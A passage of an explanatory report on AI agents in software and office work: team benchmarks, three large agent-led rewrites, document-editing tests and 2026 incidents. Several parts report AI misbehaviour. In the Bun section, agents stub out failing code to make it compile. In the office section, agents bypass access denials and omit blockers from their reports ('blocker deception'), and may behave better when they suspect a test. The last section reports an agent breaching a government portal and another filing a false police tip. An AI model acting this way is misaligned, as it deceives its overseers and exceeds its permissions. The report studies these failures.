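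Extra planners remained useful as teams grew. With 16 cheap planners, a Sol lead came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost, though the large team ran only once. Extra programmers and testers stopped helping beyond four. As teams added programmers, each got a smaller piece of the work and together they wrote a larger share of the code, but the lead did no more final checking for 16 pieces than for two. Letting workers message each other did not help either, much as in CooperBench, and lowered all-Luna teams' scores by 4 to 7 points.

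Planning may matter less on other jobs. The Commit0 benchmark provides a library's file layout and its tests, so agents have little to plan or discover. Delegating the writing of code worked best there in eight of ten settings. This is weak evidence, because the version that Samway and colleagues used has only 16 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol already solves many of them perfectly. But it makes sense that extra agents help most with whatever part of a job is holding it back.

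### Why one study finds larger gains on hard tasks and the other on easy ones

Samway and colleagues found that teams generally helped most on easy tasks, while Lyu and colleagues found larger gains on hard ones. The results seem to conflict because both studies used ProgramBench and GPT-5.6 Sol.

A likely explanation is how long the single agents worked. In Samway and colleagues' study, they used a medium level of reasoning, stopped after about two minutes and 20 actions, and scored 52% to 58% over all 200 tasks. In Lyu and colleagues' study, they used a much higher level of reasoning and worked for 39 minutes on average. They scored 76%, even though a third of their tasks were hard, compared with fewer than one in ten in the whole benchmark.

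On easy programs, an agent that stops after two minutes probably misses many things that any helper could find. After 39 minutes, few of those are left. Lyu and colleagues' single agent already scored above 90% on 11 of its 30 tasks, so there was room for large gains mainly on the hard ones. If this is right, both studies show that a team helps when a single agent stops before earning points that are easy to get.

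Neither study tested this explanation. A direct test would let Lyu and colleagues' single agent continue until it had spent as much as their team. Samway and colleagues' study is also limited in what it can show about teams because its budgets were small. Their most expensive GPT-5.6 team spent $2.55 per task, less than half of what Lyu and colleagues' single agent spent with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Teams on other kinds of tasks

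Research on teams that answer questions has the same problem with cost. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reexamined nine published studies, five of which compared teams with both a single attempt by one model and several independent attempts combined by a fixed rule, such as taking the most common answer. Teams beat the single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they did no better than the repeated attempts. In a study by Choi and colleagues, one attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among the five agents' first answers, before any debate, 74.7%.

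These nine studies are not a representative sample, because six are skeptical audits of other people's claims about teams. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own main experiment found no clear difference between debate and voting at similar cost, but it used Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model. Voting also works only for short answers. Two agents writing programs of several thousand lines will never produce the same one, so there is no most common answer to pick, and choosing the best program requires tests.

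Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that required combining several facts. Single agents did best or were statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which left almost no room to reason. The study used models from 2025, such as Gemini 2.5.

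Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason. If *Y* is the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in view, and *M* the messages that team members write on the basis of *C*, then

**I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)**

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot reveal more about the answer than the full text it came from. The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything in view, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when it doesn't. The agent that spent an hour on the colors in delta is a good example. The formula also assumes that the agents learn nothing new along the way, whereas a subagent that runs a program does learn something. A single agent could run it too, but as Lyu and colleagues saw, it often stops before it has.

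*EvoMAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result in favor of teams, using a system that designs a new team for each task. The system tries several designs, has a model judge the results, changes or combines the most promising designs, and uses the best one. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it solved 79.1% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, which matched the best published results. It also beat teams designed by people and by earlier automatic methods.

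However, finding a good design takes many runs. The system weighs a design's quality against the tokens and time needed to run that team once, but leaves out the work of creating and revising the designs. For a fair comparison, a single agent would also need several attempts at each bug and the same judge to choose among them. The 79.1% therefore shows that a well-designed team can fix many bugs, but not that a team is the best use of the money.

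### The price of tokens and the time of people

None of these experiments includes a human supervisor, so a team that does worse than a single agent using the same number of tokens could still be the better choice for its user if it needs less supervision.

On the random ProgramBench tasks with GPT-6.1 Sol, subagents added $8.80 to the cost of each program. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, that is the price of three and a half minutes of a developer's work. Using the team would be worth the price if its higher score saved a developer even five minutes of finding and reporting errors.

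But teams also write more code. On 20 ProgramBench tasks with GPT-6.1 Sol, the median program had 2,563 lines when subagents helped and 1,738 when one agent worked alone. A developer who reads all the code would need far more than three and a half minutes for the additional 825 lines, unless shorter functions and more files make the whole program much quicker to understand.

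## One engineer directing many agents: three large software projects

Extra code takes less work to supervise if nobody has to read all of it. In each of three large projects from 2026, one engineer directed many agents and left most of the checking to tests, existing programs and other agents. The engineers described their own projects, and all three work for companies that sell coding agents. Jarred Sumner and Nicholas Carlini work for Anthropic, and Stephen Toub works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Companies also prefer to publicize projects that went well. The accounts are therefore good evidence of how such supervision works, but not of how often it succeeds.

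### Bun: 535,000 lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Sumner originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which developers manage memory by hand, and it had crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects much of the code that causes such bugs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust between May 3 and May 14.

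Sumner made the main decisions before the agents wrote any code. He chose to port everything at once, because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the old parts with the new. He also wanted the Rust code to closely resemble the Zig code, so that his team could still maintain it. He then spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three, the agents started on all 1,448 files.

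For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it for errors and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong, like the fresh reviewers Yan recommends. One reviewer caught code that had compiled without errors but released memory another part of the program was still using. At the peak, four of these workflows ran at once, each with 16 agents.

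About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to interfere with one another. One set aside unfinished changes, another brought them back, and then an agent discarded all unsaved work. Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow's instructions to forbid such commands, and later split the agents among four copies of the project. When he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced some failing functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. His general rule was to fix the process that produced the code rather than edit the code by hand.

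Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they work regardless of the language Bun is written in. On one operating system, there are 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million separate checks. The tests could run once the agents had fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, and the number of failing test files then fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the port after every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

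He monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days, reading their output and having Claude change their instructions, but he does not count his interventions. He also read much of the new code next to the old. Using the models up to the merge cost about $165,000 at list prices.

By July 8, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions (errors the port had introduced). In one, an agent had left a temporary number where the original calculated a size. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit and crashed. More than a million checks had not revealed the error. But the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release, though some of those fixes may come from work after the port.

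Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 17, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. Willison confirmed the switch in July by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code.

On July 27, more than ten weeks after the merge, Bun still had no regular release of the Rust version, according to *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026). The project's automated account had 2,475 open pull requests, up from 1,277 on July 9, although some did not concern Rust code. Lockwood argues that the $165,000 leaves out the cost of running the tests and of everything after the merge. He calculates that the total would be approaching $800,000 if the work had continued at $10,000 a day. That daily rate is a guess, but he is right that the 11 days and the $165,000 cover only part of the job.

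### GitHub: replacing the Copilot runtime piece by piece

The Copilot runtime manages sessions, tools and model calls for GitHub's coding agent. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes the runtime's move from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust, which took about 14.5 weeks.

Toub chose the gradual approach that Sumner had rejected. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that agents ported one component per pull request, directly into the main code, and that the team published 135 releases along the way. In the meantime, old and new code had to work together through an interface called N-API (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026). This took extra work, but users received the new code in small portions, and the rest of the team could keep adding features.

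Each agent session had its own copy of the project and its own branch, a separate line of changes. A session could start child sessions, which worked separately from it. Downie (2026) reports in *Making the migration affordable* that 15 child sessions worked on the component that coordinates sessions. The project's existing end-to-end tests, which check the whole program, ran against the replacement code throughout.

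GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that let other programming languages use the runtime.

The port used about $120,000 worth of tokens and, by Toub's own accounting, roughly three weeks of his time, or about one working day in five over 14.5 weeks. Even if he had spent all of those 120 or so hours reading, he would have had to read almost two lines a second to finish the 800,000 lines of new code. Jovanović notes that no human read all of it. The port arrived in 128 pull requests, which would average more than 6,000 lines each, so the reviewers must have relied heavily on the tests.

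### Anthropic: a C compiler from 16 agents

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a computer can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write one for the language C in early 2026. Unlike the other two projects, this was a test of what the model could do, and nobody needed the compiler.

Each agent chose what looked like the next obvious task, and no main agent divided the work. The agent claimed its task by writing a small file, which kept the others from starting on it. When it finished, it merged its work with the other agents' changes, and a new session began with an empty context. Some agents had standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or maintaining the documentation.

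Carlini chose some features of the design and set the goals, including that the compiler should be able to build Linux. He spent most of his effort on writing tests and presenting their results in a form the agents could use. For example, he kept the printed output short so that it would not fill up their context. He did not supervise individual sessions, but he watched for recurring mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes. These interventions justify the "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026).

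His most important intervention was to make it possible to divide the work among the agents again. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could fix a different one. But building Linux was a single huge task, and all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of Linux's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of the rest with the new one. If the result did not work, the fault lay in the files compiled by the new compiler, and an agent could narrow it down further, so different agents could look for different bugs.

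After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, the compiler had about 100,000 lines. It could build Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But it couldn't replace a real compiler. It failed on some projects, and its programs ran less efficiently than GCC's did with all optimizations switched off. Its output was too large for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, so it called GCC for that step, which Carlini describes as cheating. He tried hard to remove several of these limitations but mostly failed, because fixes kept breaking other things. Lockwood reports that by late July nobody had changed the code for months.

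Carlini, who used to look for security holes for a living, writes that passing tests make it easy to assume a job is done. He worries about programmers releasing software they have never checked personally.

### Measured costs and estimated savings

| | Bun | Copilot runtime | C compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days to the merge | 14.5 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Cost of model use | $165,000 | $120,000 | just under $20,000 |
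| Engineer's time | Most of the 11 days | About 3 weeks, plus colleagues' work | No figure |
| Main check | Bun's existing tests | Existing end-to-end tests | Compiler test suites and GCC |
| Builder's estimate for people without agents | 3 engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two | Far more than $20,000 |

The last row contains opinions. The other rows contain records, except for Toub's three weeks, which is his own accounting. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, three engineers would cost about $900,000 for a year. Even if Sumner's estimate were three times too high, the port would still have been cheaper than doing it by hand, counting only the work up to the merge. If Lockwood's $800,000 were correct, most of the saving would disappear, though a team working by hand would also have had errors to fix after merging.

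The estimates could also be too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how engineers expect a rewrite to take nine months but end up needing 18 or more, because the old program keeps gaining features that they also have to port. An 11-day port largely avoids this problem.

Sumner says his team would never have done the port by hand, and Toub says agents made this whole category of project feasible. If they are right, the benefit of using agents was better software, such as Bun's lower memory use, rather than a year of saved work, and the projects should be judged on whether those improvements were worth the money.

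The people in charge also had unusual expertise. Fortune (2026) urges extreme caution in treating Bun as a model for business, because Sumner created the program and knows it better than anyone. Toub is a Distinguished Engineer, one of Microsoft's most senior technical ranks. Someone who knew less about the software might have accepted the empty stand-ins, or not known which Zig patterns would cause trouble in Rust.

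### Large projects without an existing program to copy

All three projects had an unusually clear test of success. Engineer's Codex points out that in a rewrite, the old program serves as the specification. Agents still tend to miss its hidden behavior, as several of Bun's regressions illustrate. Carlini's compiler was new, but he could use test suites and a finished compiler from decades of work on C to check it. With a new product, people have to decide how it should feel to use and whether a feature should exist, and they often find out only by trying.

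Many of the large agent projects that companies publicize are rewrites. Engineer's Codex lists others at Shopify, X and Discord, and Jaloza (2026), in *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*, describes how Microsoft moved that product's runtime from Python to Rust while it was in use. A Microsoft job advertisement set a target of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code", and Bun's port was faster up to the merge, at almost 49,000 lines a day. But van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernize systems of several million lines in months. An old government or banking system that needs rewriting may have few tests, and the people who wrote it may have left long ago.

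OpenAI has described a software project that started from an empty repository. Over five months, a team that began with three engineers had Codex produce about a million lines of code and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. GPT-5, a 2025 model, wrote the early code. According to *Harness Engineering*, ericfode's summary of OpenAI's post, the engineers specified what they wanted and built the environment and feedback that the agents worked with. They released a working product and estimated that it took a tenth of the usual time.

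So agents can build large software without a program to copy, but this project took much more human work. OpenAI's three engineers spent five months on it, or about 65 weeks of work compared with Toub's three weeks, which is about 17 times as much per line of code. Their pull requests were also smaller, averaging under 700 lines. The lack of a reference program is probably not the only cause, because OpenAI used an older model and the figure for GitHub omits the time of Toub's colleagues. Both comparisons also rely on lines of code, which are a poor measure of how difficult the software was.

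### How many agents one person can direct

Researchers who study people operating several robots use a formula called *fan-out*:

**fan-out = *U* / *A* + 1**

where *U* is the time an agent can run unattended and *A* the attention it then needs from the person. While one agent runs for *U* minutes, the person can serve *U*/*A* others. With 20 minutes unattended and 5 minutes of attention, the limit is 20/5 + 1 = 5 agents. If corrections raise the attention to 10 minutes, it falls to 3.

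Output falls by more than the drop from five agents to three suggests. Five agents that each need 5 minutes of the engineer's attention per round complete 12 rounds of work an hour, while three agents that each need 10 minutes complete 6. The engineer is busy the whole time in both cases, so another agent would only wait its turn. The engineer can then get more done only by reducing the attention each round requires.

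The number of agents one developer can direct can be very low for ordinary delegated tasks. The export button in the web shop took an average of 55 minutes of the developer's time, including the request, the check and possible corrections. If the agent works for 40 minutes, the fan-out is 40/55 + 1, or about 1.7, so the developer could not keep even two agents busy. A faster agent would lower the fan-out, because it would finish sooner but leave just as much to check.

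Even this limit is optimistic, because the formula assumes that agents need help one at a time, while in practice several may finish at once. It also leaves out the time a person needs to remember what each agent was doing. If remembering adds 3 minutes to the 5 minutes in the first example, the limit drops from 5 agents to 3.5.

Sumner could run 64 agents because he supervised four workflows rather than each agent individually. One person can keep up with four workflows if each runs unattended for three times as long as it needs attention. Inside each workflow, other agents reviewed the code, and the compiler and tests showed whether it worked. When Sumner corrected an instruction, the correction reached every agent at once. Carlini's work on his tests likewise helped all 16 of his agents. Supervising this way takes hardly any more attention as the number of agents grows, but it requires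 tests that can substitute for a person's judgment.

None of the three projects shows whether one engineer does better with many agents than with one, because nobody did the work both ways. Records of ordinary use show that agents often run for long stretches between messages. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, examined a sample of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026 and found that users' messages were sparse, with an average of about 59 model calls per session. Engineers could direct a second agent during those stretches, but the records don't show that people who do so finish more.

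In METR's staff records, the person who ran the most agents at once also had the highest estimated time savings, but that person may have been more skilled or had work that was easier to divide. A fair trial would randomly assign developers to direct one agent or several. It would count only work that someone had checked and accepted, because developers can start more agents than they can supervise.

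## Agents doing office work

The port of Bun could rely on more than a million automatic checks, but a budget, a contract or a sales report usually has none. Someone has to read it to judge whether it is good.

Suppose the owner of the web shop asks an agent to turn a year of invoices into a report for a bank. Whether the report is convincing depends on the loan officer, and no program can test that in advance. Errors are also easy to overlook. If the agent enters a payment of $1,200 as $12,000, the table still looks tidy and its columns still add up. A similar slip in code might crash the program or fail a test, but to find this one the owner has to check the report against the invoices, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

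Three benchmarks have tested AI on office work. One measures what happens to a document over many edits, another compares single pieces of professional work by AI with an expert's, and the third uses whole freelance projects. The same model can appear nearly useful on one benchmark and far from useful on another.

### Damage that builds up over repeated edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much damage models do when a person keeps handing them the same document. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of text document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and music notation. The documents are real, taken from the internet, and mostly a few pages long.

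Normally an expert would have to check every edit. Laban and colleagues avoided this by choosing edits that a model can reverse. In one, the model splits a nonprofit's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it then merges the files back into a single ledger in order of date. A perfect model would end up with the original content, so any difference is damage. The score after *k* edits is

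**RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)**

where *s* is the original document, *ŝ* the version after *k* edits, and *sim* a measure of similarity that equals 1 when the content is the same.

The researchers wrote a separate program for each kind of document to calculate similarity. The recipe program compares ingredients, steps and tips. A model loses no points for writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g, but it loses many for writing 800 g.

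Each run had ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and nobody corrected the document along the way. The model also received related files that it did not need, as it might in a real office. For five of the 19 models, the table shows the average similarity to the original and the share of runs with at least one severe error, meaning a round trip that lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a severe error |
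|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

The three strongest models dropped or corrupted 25% of the content on average. Most of that content was still in the document but wrong, whereas weaker models more often left things out. This makes the stronger models' errors harder to find. An owner who knows that the ledger has 300 entries can find out that ten are missing by counting them, but counting won't reveal that ten amounts have changed.

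Severe errors account for about 80% of the damage, so a typical document survives several edits almost intact and then loses a large part of its content at once. Gemini made a severe error on the first round trip in 6.5% of runs. About a third of the other runs had one later, so a user who checks the first edit closely and finds nothing wrong still can't trust later edits.

How far a user can trust a model also depends on the type of document. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work on a document type if it still scores at least 98% after 20 edits. Of the 19 models, 17 met this standard on Python code, the only one of the 52 types on which most models did. Gemini, the best model, met it on 11 types. Someone used to trusting an agent with code may therefore trust it too much with an earnings statement, where the models did worse.

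GPT-5.2 also had more trouble with edits that reorganize the whole document, such as splitting, merging and sorting into categories, than with local wording changes. Reorganized documents are the hardest to check. After a local change, the user can compare the old and new versions and read the few lines that differ, but this doesn't help when the agent has split a ledger into eight files, because every line has moved.

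### Tools, longer documents and newer models

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and returned the complete edited document as text, so they were not agents in the full sense. Laban and colleagues also tested four OpenAI models with tools to read and write files and run code. All four did worse with tools, by 6 points on average, even though an agent can change one line and leave the rest of the file alone. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%.

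One reason is that the models seldom used the tools in ways that would have helped. They mostly wrote out the new files themselves, and even GPT-5.4 ran code for only 45% of its edits. The tools also put two to five times as much text in the models' context. But the program around the models was basic, as the researchers point out, and commercial agents have better ones. The gap was also smaller for the two newer models than for the two older ones. The result shows that giving a model tools does not automatically protect a document, but it is weak evidence about a well-designed office agent of late 2026.

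The benchmark's documents are short by office standards, and longer ones suffer more damage. Over 20 edits, GPT-5.4 kept 91% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 60% in documents of 10,000 tokens (roughly 15 pages). Removing the unneeded files raised its score from 71.5% to 77.8%, so users can prevent some errors by giving the agent only the files it needs. The damage continued more slowly in longer runs, and after 100 edits its score was below 60%.

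Newer models do much better. GPT-4o scored 14.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 71.5%, though the versions tested are only 16 months apart. The newest models in the study date from March 2026, so the 25% loss may not apply to current models.

The 25% figure measures the damage done without supervision. In the experiment, nobody looked at the document for 20 edits, while a careful user who noticed a ruined ledger would go back to an earlier copy. But every instruction in the test was complete and clear. Real users are often vague, which Laban and colleagues expect would add to the damage.

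Using a second model to check the work, as coding teams do with reviewing agents, didn't work well here. GPT-5.4's ratings of how similar two versions of a document were agreed only moderately with the specialized programs' scores and explained at most a quarter of the variation in them. Ledger entries have a fixed form, so a program can check them. A company that uses agents on thousands of similar files might find such a program worth writing, but a person still has to read a one-off report to check it.

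### Single tasks against an expert's work

DELEGATE-52 tests only whether a model preserves what is already in a document. OpenAI's *GDPval* tests whether a model can write a good document, using tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other experts then compared a model's result with a professional's without knowing which was which.

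Office work lacks automatic tests, so the blind comparison relies on the kind of people who would judge such work in practice. In October 2025, the best models were approaching the experts' quality, and scores had been rising at a roughly steady rate. Models also did better when given more context about the task, though in an office someone has to spend time supplying it.

High quality saved surprisingly little time, however. GPT-5's work was at least as good as the expert's 39% of the time, yet using it made the work only 1.12 times as fast. With 109 minutes for each review and 404 for redoing each of the other 61% of tasks, the expected time was

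**109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 355 minutes**

plus a few minutes for the model to run. The expert saves less than an hour on a job of almost seven hours, and spends about 246 of the remaining minutes redoing work.

The expert could instead ask the model to try again. If each attempt had the same 39% chance of success, it would take 2.6 attempts on average, and reviewing them would take about 280 minutes, 1.4 times as fast as working alone. This estimate is optimistic, because a model that has failed a task once is more likely than average to fail it again.

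Better models change the result considerably. With a success rate of 70%, the first method would take 230 minutes and be 1.8 times as fast. With a perfect model, it would be 3.7 times as fast, and the expert would spend all their time checking.

These figures may overstate the time needed, because a report that loses to an expert's may need only an hour of repairs. If that were true of half the failures, the expected time with GPT-5 would fall from 355 minutes to about 250. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every bad result, so, like the break-even rule, it leaves out the harm from missed errors.

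### Whole projects for a paying client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on larger jobs. The benchmark, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, product design, video animation, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. The agent received the client's brief and files and had to deliver the finished work.

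People compared each agent's work with what the freelancer had delivered and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as commissioned work. Of the agents tested in October 2025, Manus did best, succeeding on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). GPT-5 succeeded on four (1.7%). Many of the failed deliveries were incomplete, had damaged files or looked amateurish.

These scores are for agents from 2025, and models have improved too much since then for the scores to show how many projects an agent could finish today. The benchmark counts a project only if the agent completes all of it to a professional standard without help. If an agent produces a usable floor plan but a person has to redo the rendering, the agent has saved some work but still scores zero on that project. The 2.5% is therefore the share of projects a client could have handed over completely. With a person's help, agents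 could probably have taken over a larger share of the work.

### Why one model gets such different scores

GPT-5 took all three tests, so its results show how much depends on the test.

| Test | What GPT-5 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DELEGATE-52 | Edit one document 20 times | 48% similarity to the original |
| *GDPval* | Complete one task that takes an expert nearly seven hours | Matched or beat the expert's work 39% of the time |
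| Remote Labor Index | Complete a whole freelance project | Acceptable on 1.7% of projects |

Part of the gap between 39% and 1.7% comes from the size of the jobs. Suppose a project has four parts, a model has a 39% chance of doing each one well, and the client rejects the whole project if any part is bad. If the parts are independent, the chance of success is 0.39⁴, or 2.3%. They are not really independent, since a model that can do one part can probably do a similar one. But the calculation shows that a model can do many single tasks well and still almost never finish a project.

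The kind of work differs too. Many of the freelance projects involve images, video or 3D models, which agents handle poorly. Laban and colleagues tried their editing method on nine image models. The best kept less than 65% similarity to the original after two edits, and about 30% after 20. The same agent could therefore work well for an accountant and badly for an animator.

The tests also measure different faults. In *GDPval*, the model usually produces something new, and an expert decides which of two finished results is better. A well-organized report can win despite a wrong number, especially if the expert doesn't notice it. DELEGATE-52 gives no credit for style and counts every number that changes. The owner needs the report to the bank to be both well made and accurate, and a high score on one test doesn't guarantee the other quality.

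None of the three studies measures how often an office worker would have to step in, or how much a short correction halfway through would improve the result. DELEGATE-52 has no user who could object, the freelance projects are judged only once, at the end, and *GDPval* calculates the cost of one review from separate measurements. Kumar and colleagues found that developers who worked with an agent in steps solved far more issues than those who handed over the whole job, and freelance projects might benefit from the same approach. A trial could compare an office worker alone, an agent alone and the two together on the same projects, counting every message and every minute of checking.

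### Emails, purchases and shared files

Office agents also send messages, update sales records and buy things, so a person who checks the result afterwards may be too late to prevent a mistake. OpenAI (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and earlier models in simulated versions of email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales programs. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, files that were easy to confuse and complicated permissions, but each could be done safely.

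OpenAI ran the tests with and without a *confirmation policy*, which is instructions on when the agent must stop and get the user's approval, such as before a purchase. Users get this policy by default. The table shows the share of runs with an unintended outcome.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
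| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

OpenAI designed the tasks to cause trouble, so these rates are higher than a user would see in ordinary work, and comparisons between them are more informative. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy prevented about four fifths of the unauthorized transactions but fewer than two fifths of the data leaks. This is probably because an agent can easily recognize that it should ask before making a purchase, while an agent that attaches the wrong spreadsheet to an email may believe it has the right one and so has no reason to stop.

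GPT-6 Astra already avoided most of the mistakes, so the policy made little difference overall, but it still reduced unauthorized transactions by about a third. Each pause takes some of the user's time, which the outcome rates don't include.

OpenAI also reported that on its internal test of risky business situations, such as sharing a dashboard too widely, Astra caused unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol and about 75% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI built this test and used it while training Astra, so the comparison with Claude deserves some caution.

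### Obstacles missing from the final report

When an agent meets an obstacle such as a locked file, it can try to get around the lock, finish without the file, or tell the user. In another of OpenAI's tests, set in various professional workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a warning or denied access in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. An agent that stops trying to get around obstacles still has to report them, or the user will not know that something is missing.

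According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception".

OpenAI tested whether models admit that a tool has failed by giving them a task that required searching and a search tool that did not work. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit the problem in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Newer models show that such a large improvement does not necessarily last, even when most other measures of the models' behavior stay about the same. A company that relaxed its checks after a good experience with one model would therefore have to test the next one too.

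Some of the improvement on the workplace tasks may also have come from the model recognizing that it was being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that tests become more misleading as models recognize them more often, so a model that only matches its predecessor's scores may have become less trustworthy. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the good result on improper actions may overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. The omissions occurred despite any such suspicion, so they could be more common in ordinary use.

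For a person who reads only the final report, an omission is worse than many visible errors, such as an unauthorized purchase, which would at least appear on a bank statement. Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to compare the terms of 12 suppliers' contracts, and one contract won't open. The agent compares the other 11 without mentioning the missing one, and recommends the cheapest of those suppliers. Every statement in the report may be true, so the owner has no reason to question it and may sign with a supplier that costs more than the one in the unopened file.

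Coding agents also fail to report gaps in their work, but a failed test or a broken feature sometimes exposes them. The owner can find gaps in the contract report only by comparing it with the folder it came from.

That comparison can be quick if the owner asks the agent at the start to list every file it opens, with the date and price from each contract, and to name anything it could not read. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex substantially reduced the omissions, so these requests are worth making. The owner still has to check the list, because the same agent writes it. Counting the rows to confirm that all 12 contracts are there takes a few seconds. Opening two or three of the contracts and checking their prices against the list takes a few minutes more, and would also catch some of the silent changes that Laban and colleagues found.

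Counting works because the owner knew in advance how many contracts there were. If the owner had asked for all the suppliers who offer a discount, there would be no known number to compare with the report. For open-ended research like this, the best check is for someone with enough time, or a program that flags failed steps, to read the agent's record of its searches and errors. An office that keeps only the finished document loses that record.

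## Incidents and hidden cheating in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal, and in July a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Nobody stopped either agent or complained about its work at the time, so a study that counts interventions would have recorded no problem in either run. Such studies also miss most cheating, because users have little reason to object to work that passes its check.

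### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was running the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from one health agency and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, Medicare. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal.

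OpenAI found the breach when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs. Its security team had documented the case by August 12, 54 days after the breach, but took another 29 days to email Services Australia. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff saw it a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard about it four days later, three months after the breach.

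OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted data, or kept its access. The prime minister objected to how long the company took to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In response to the breach, security staff investigated overnight, and the government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review.

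### The false tip

Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, one of the pages was on a police site that collects information about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the agent filled out a form indicating that it might have information about one of the cases.

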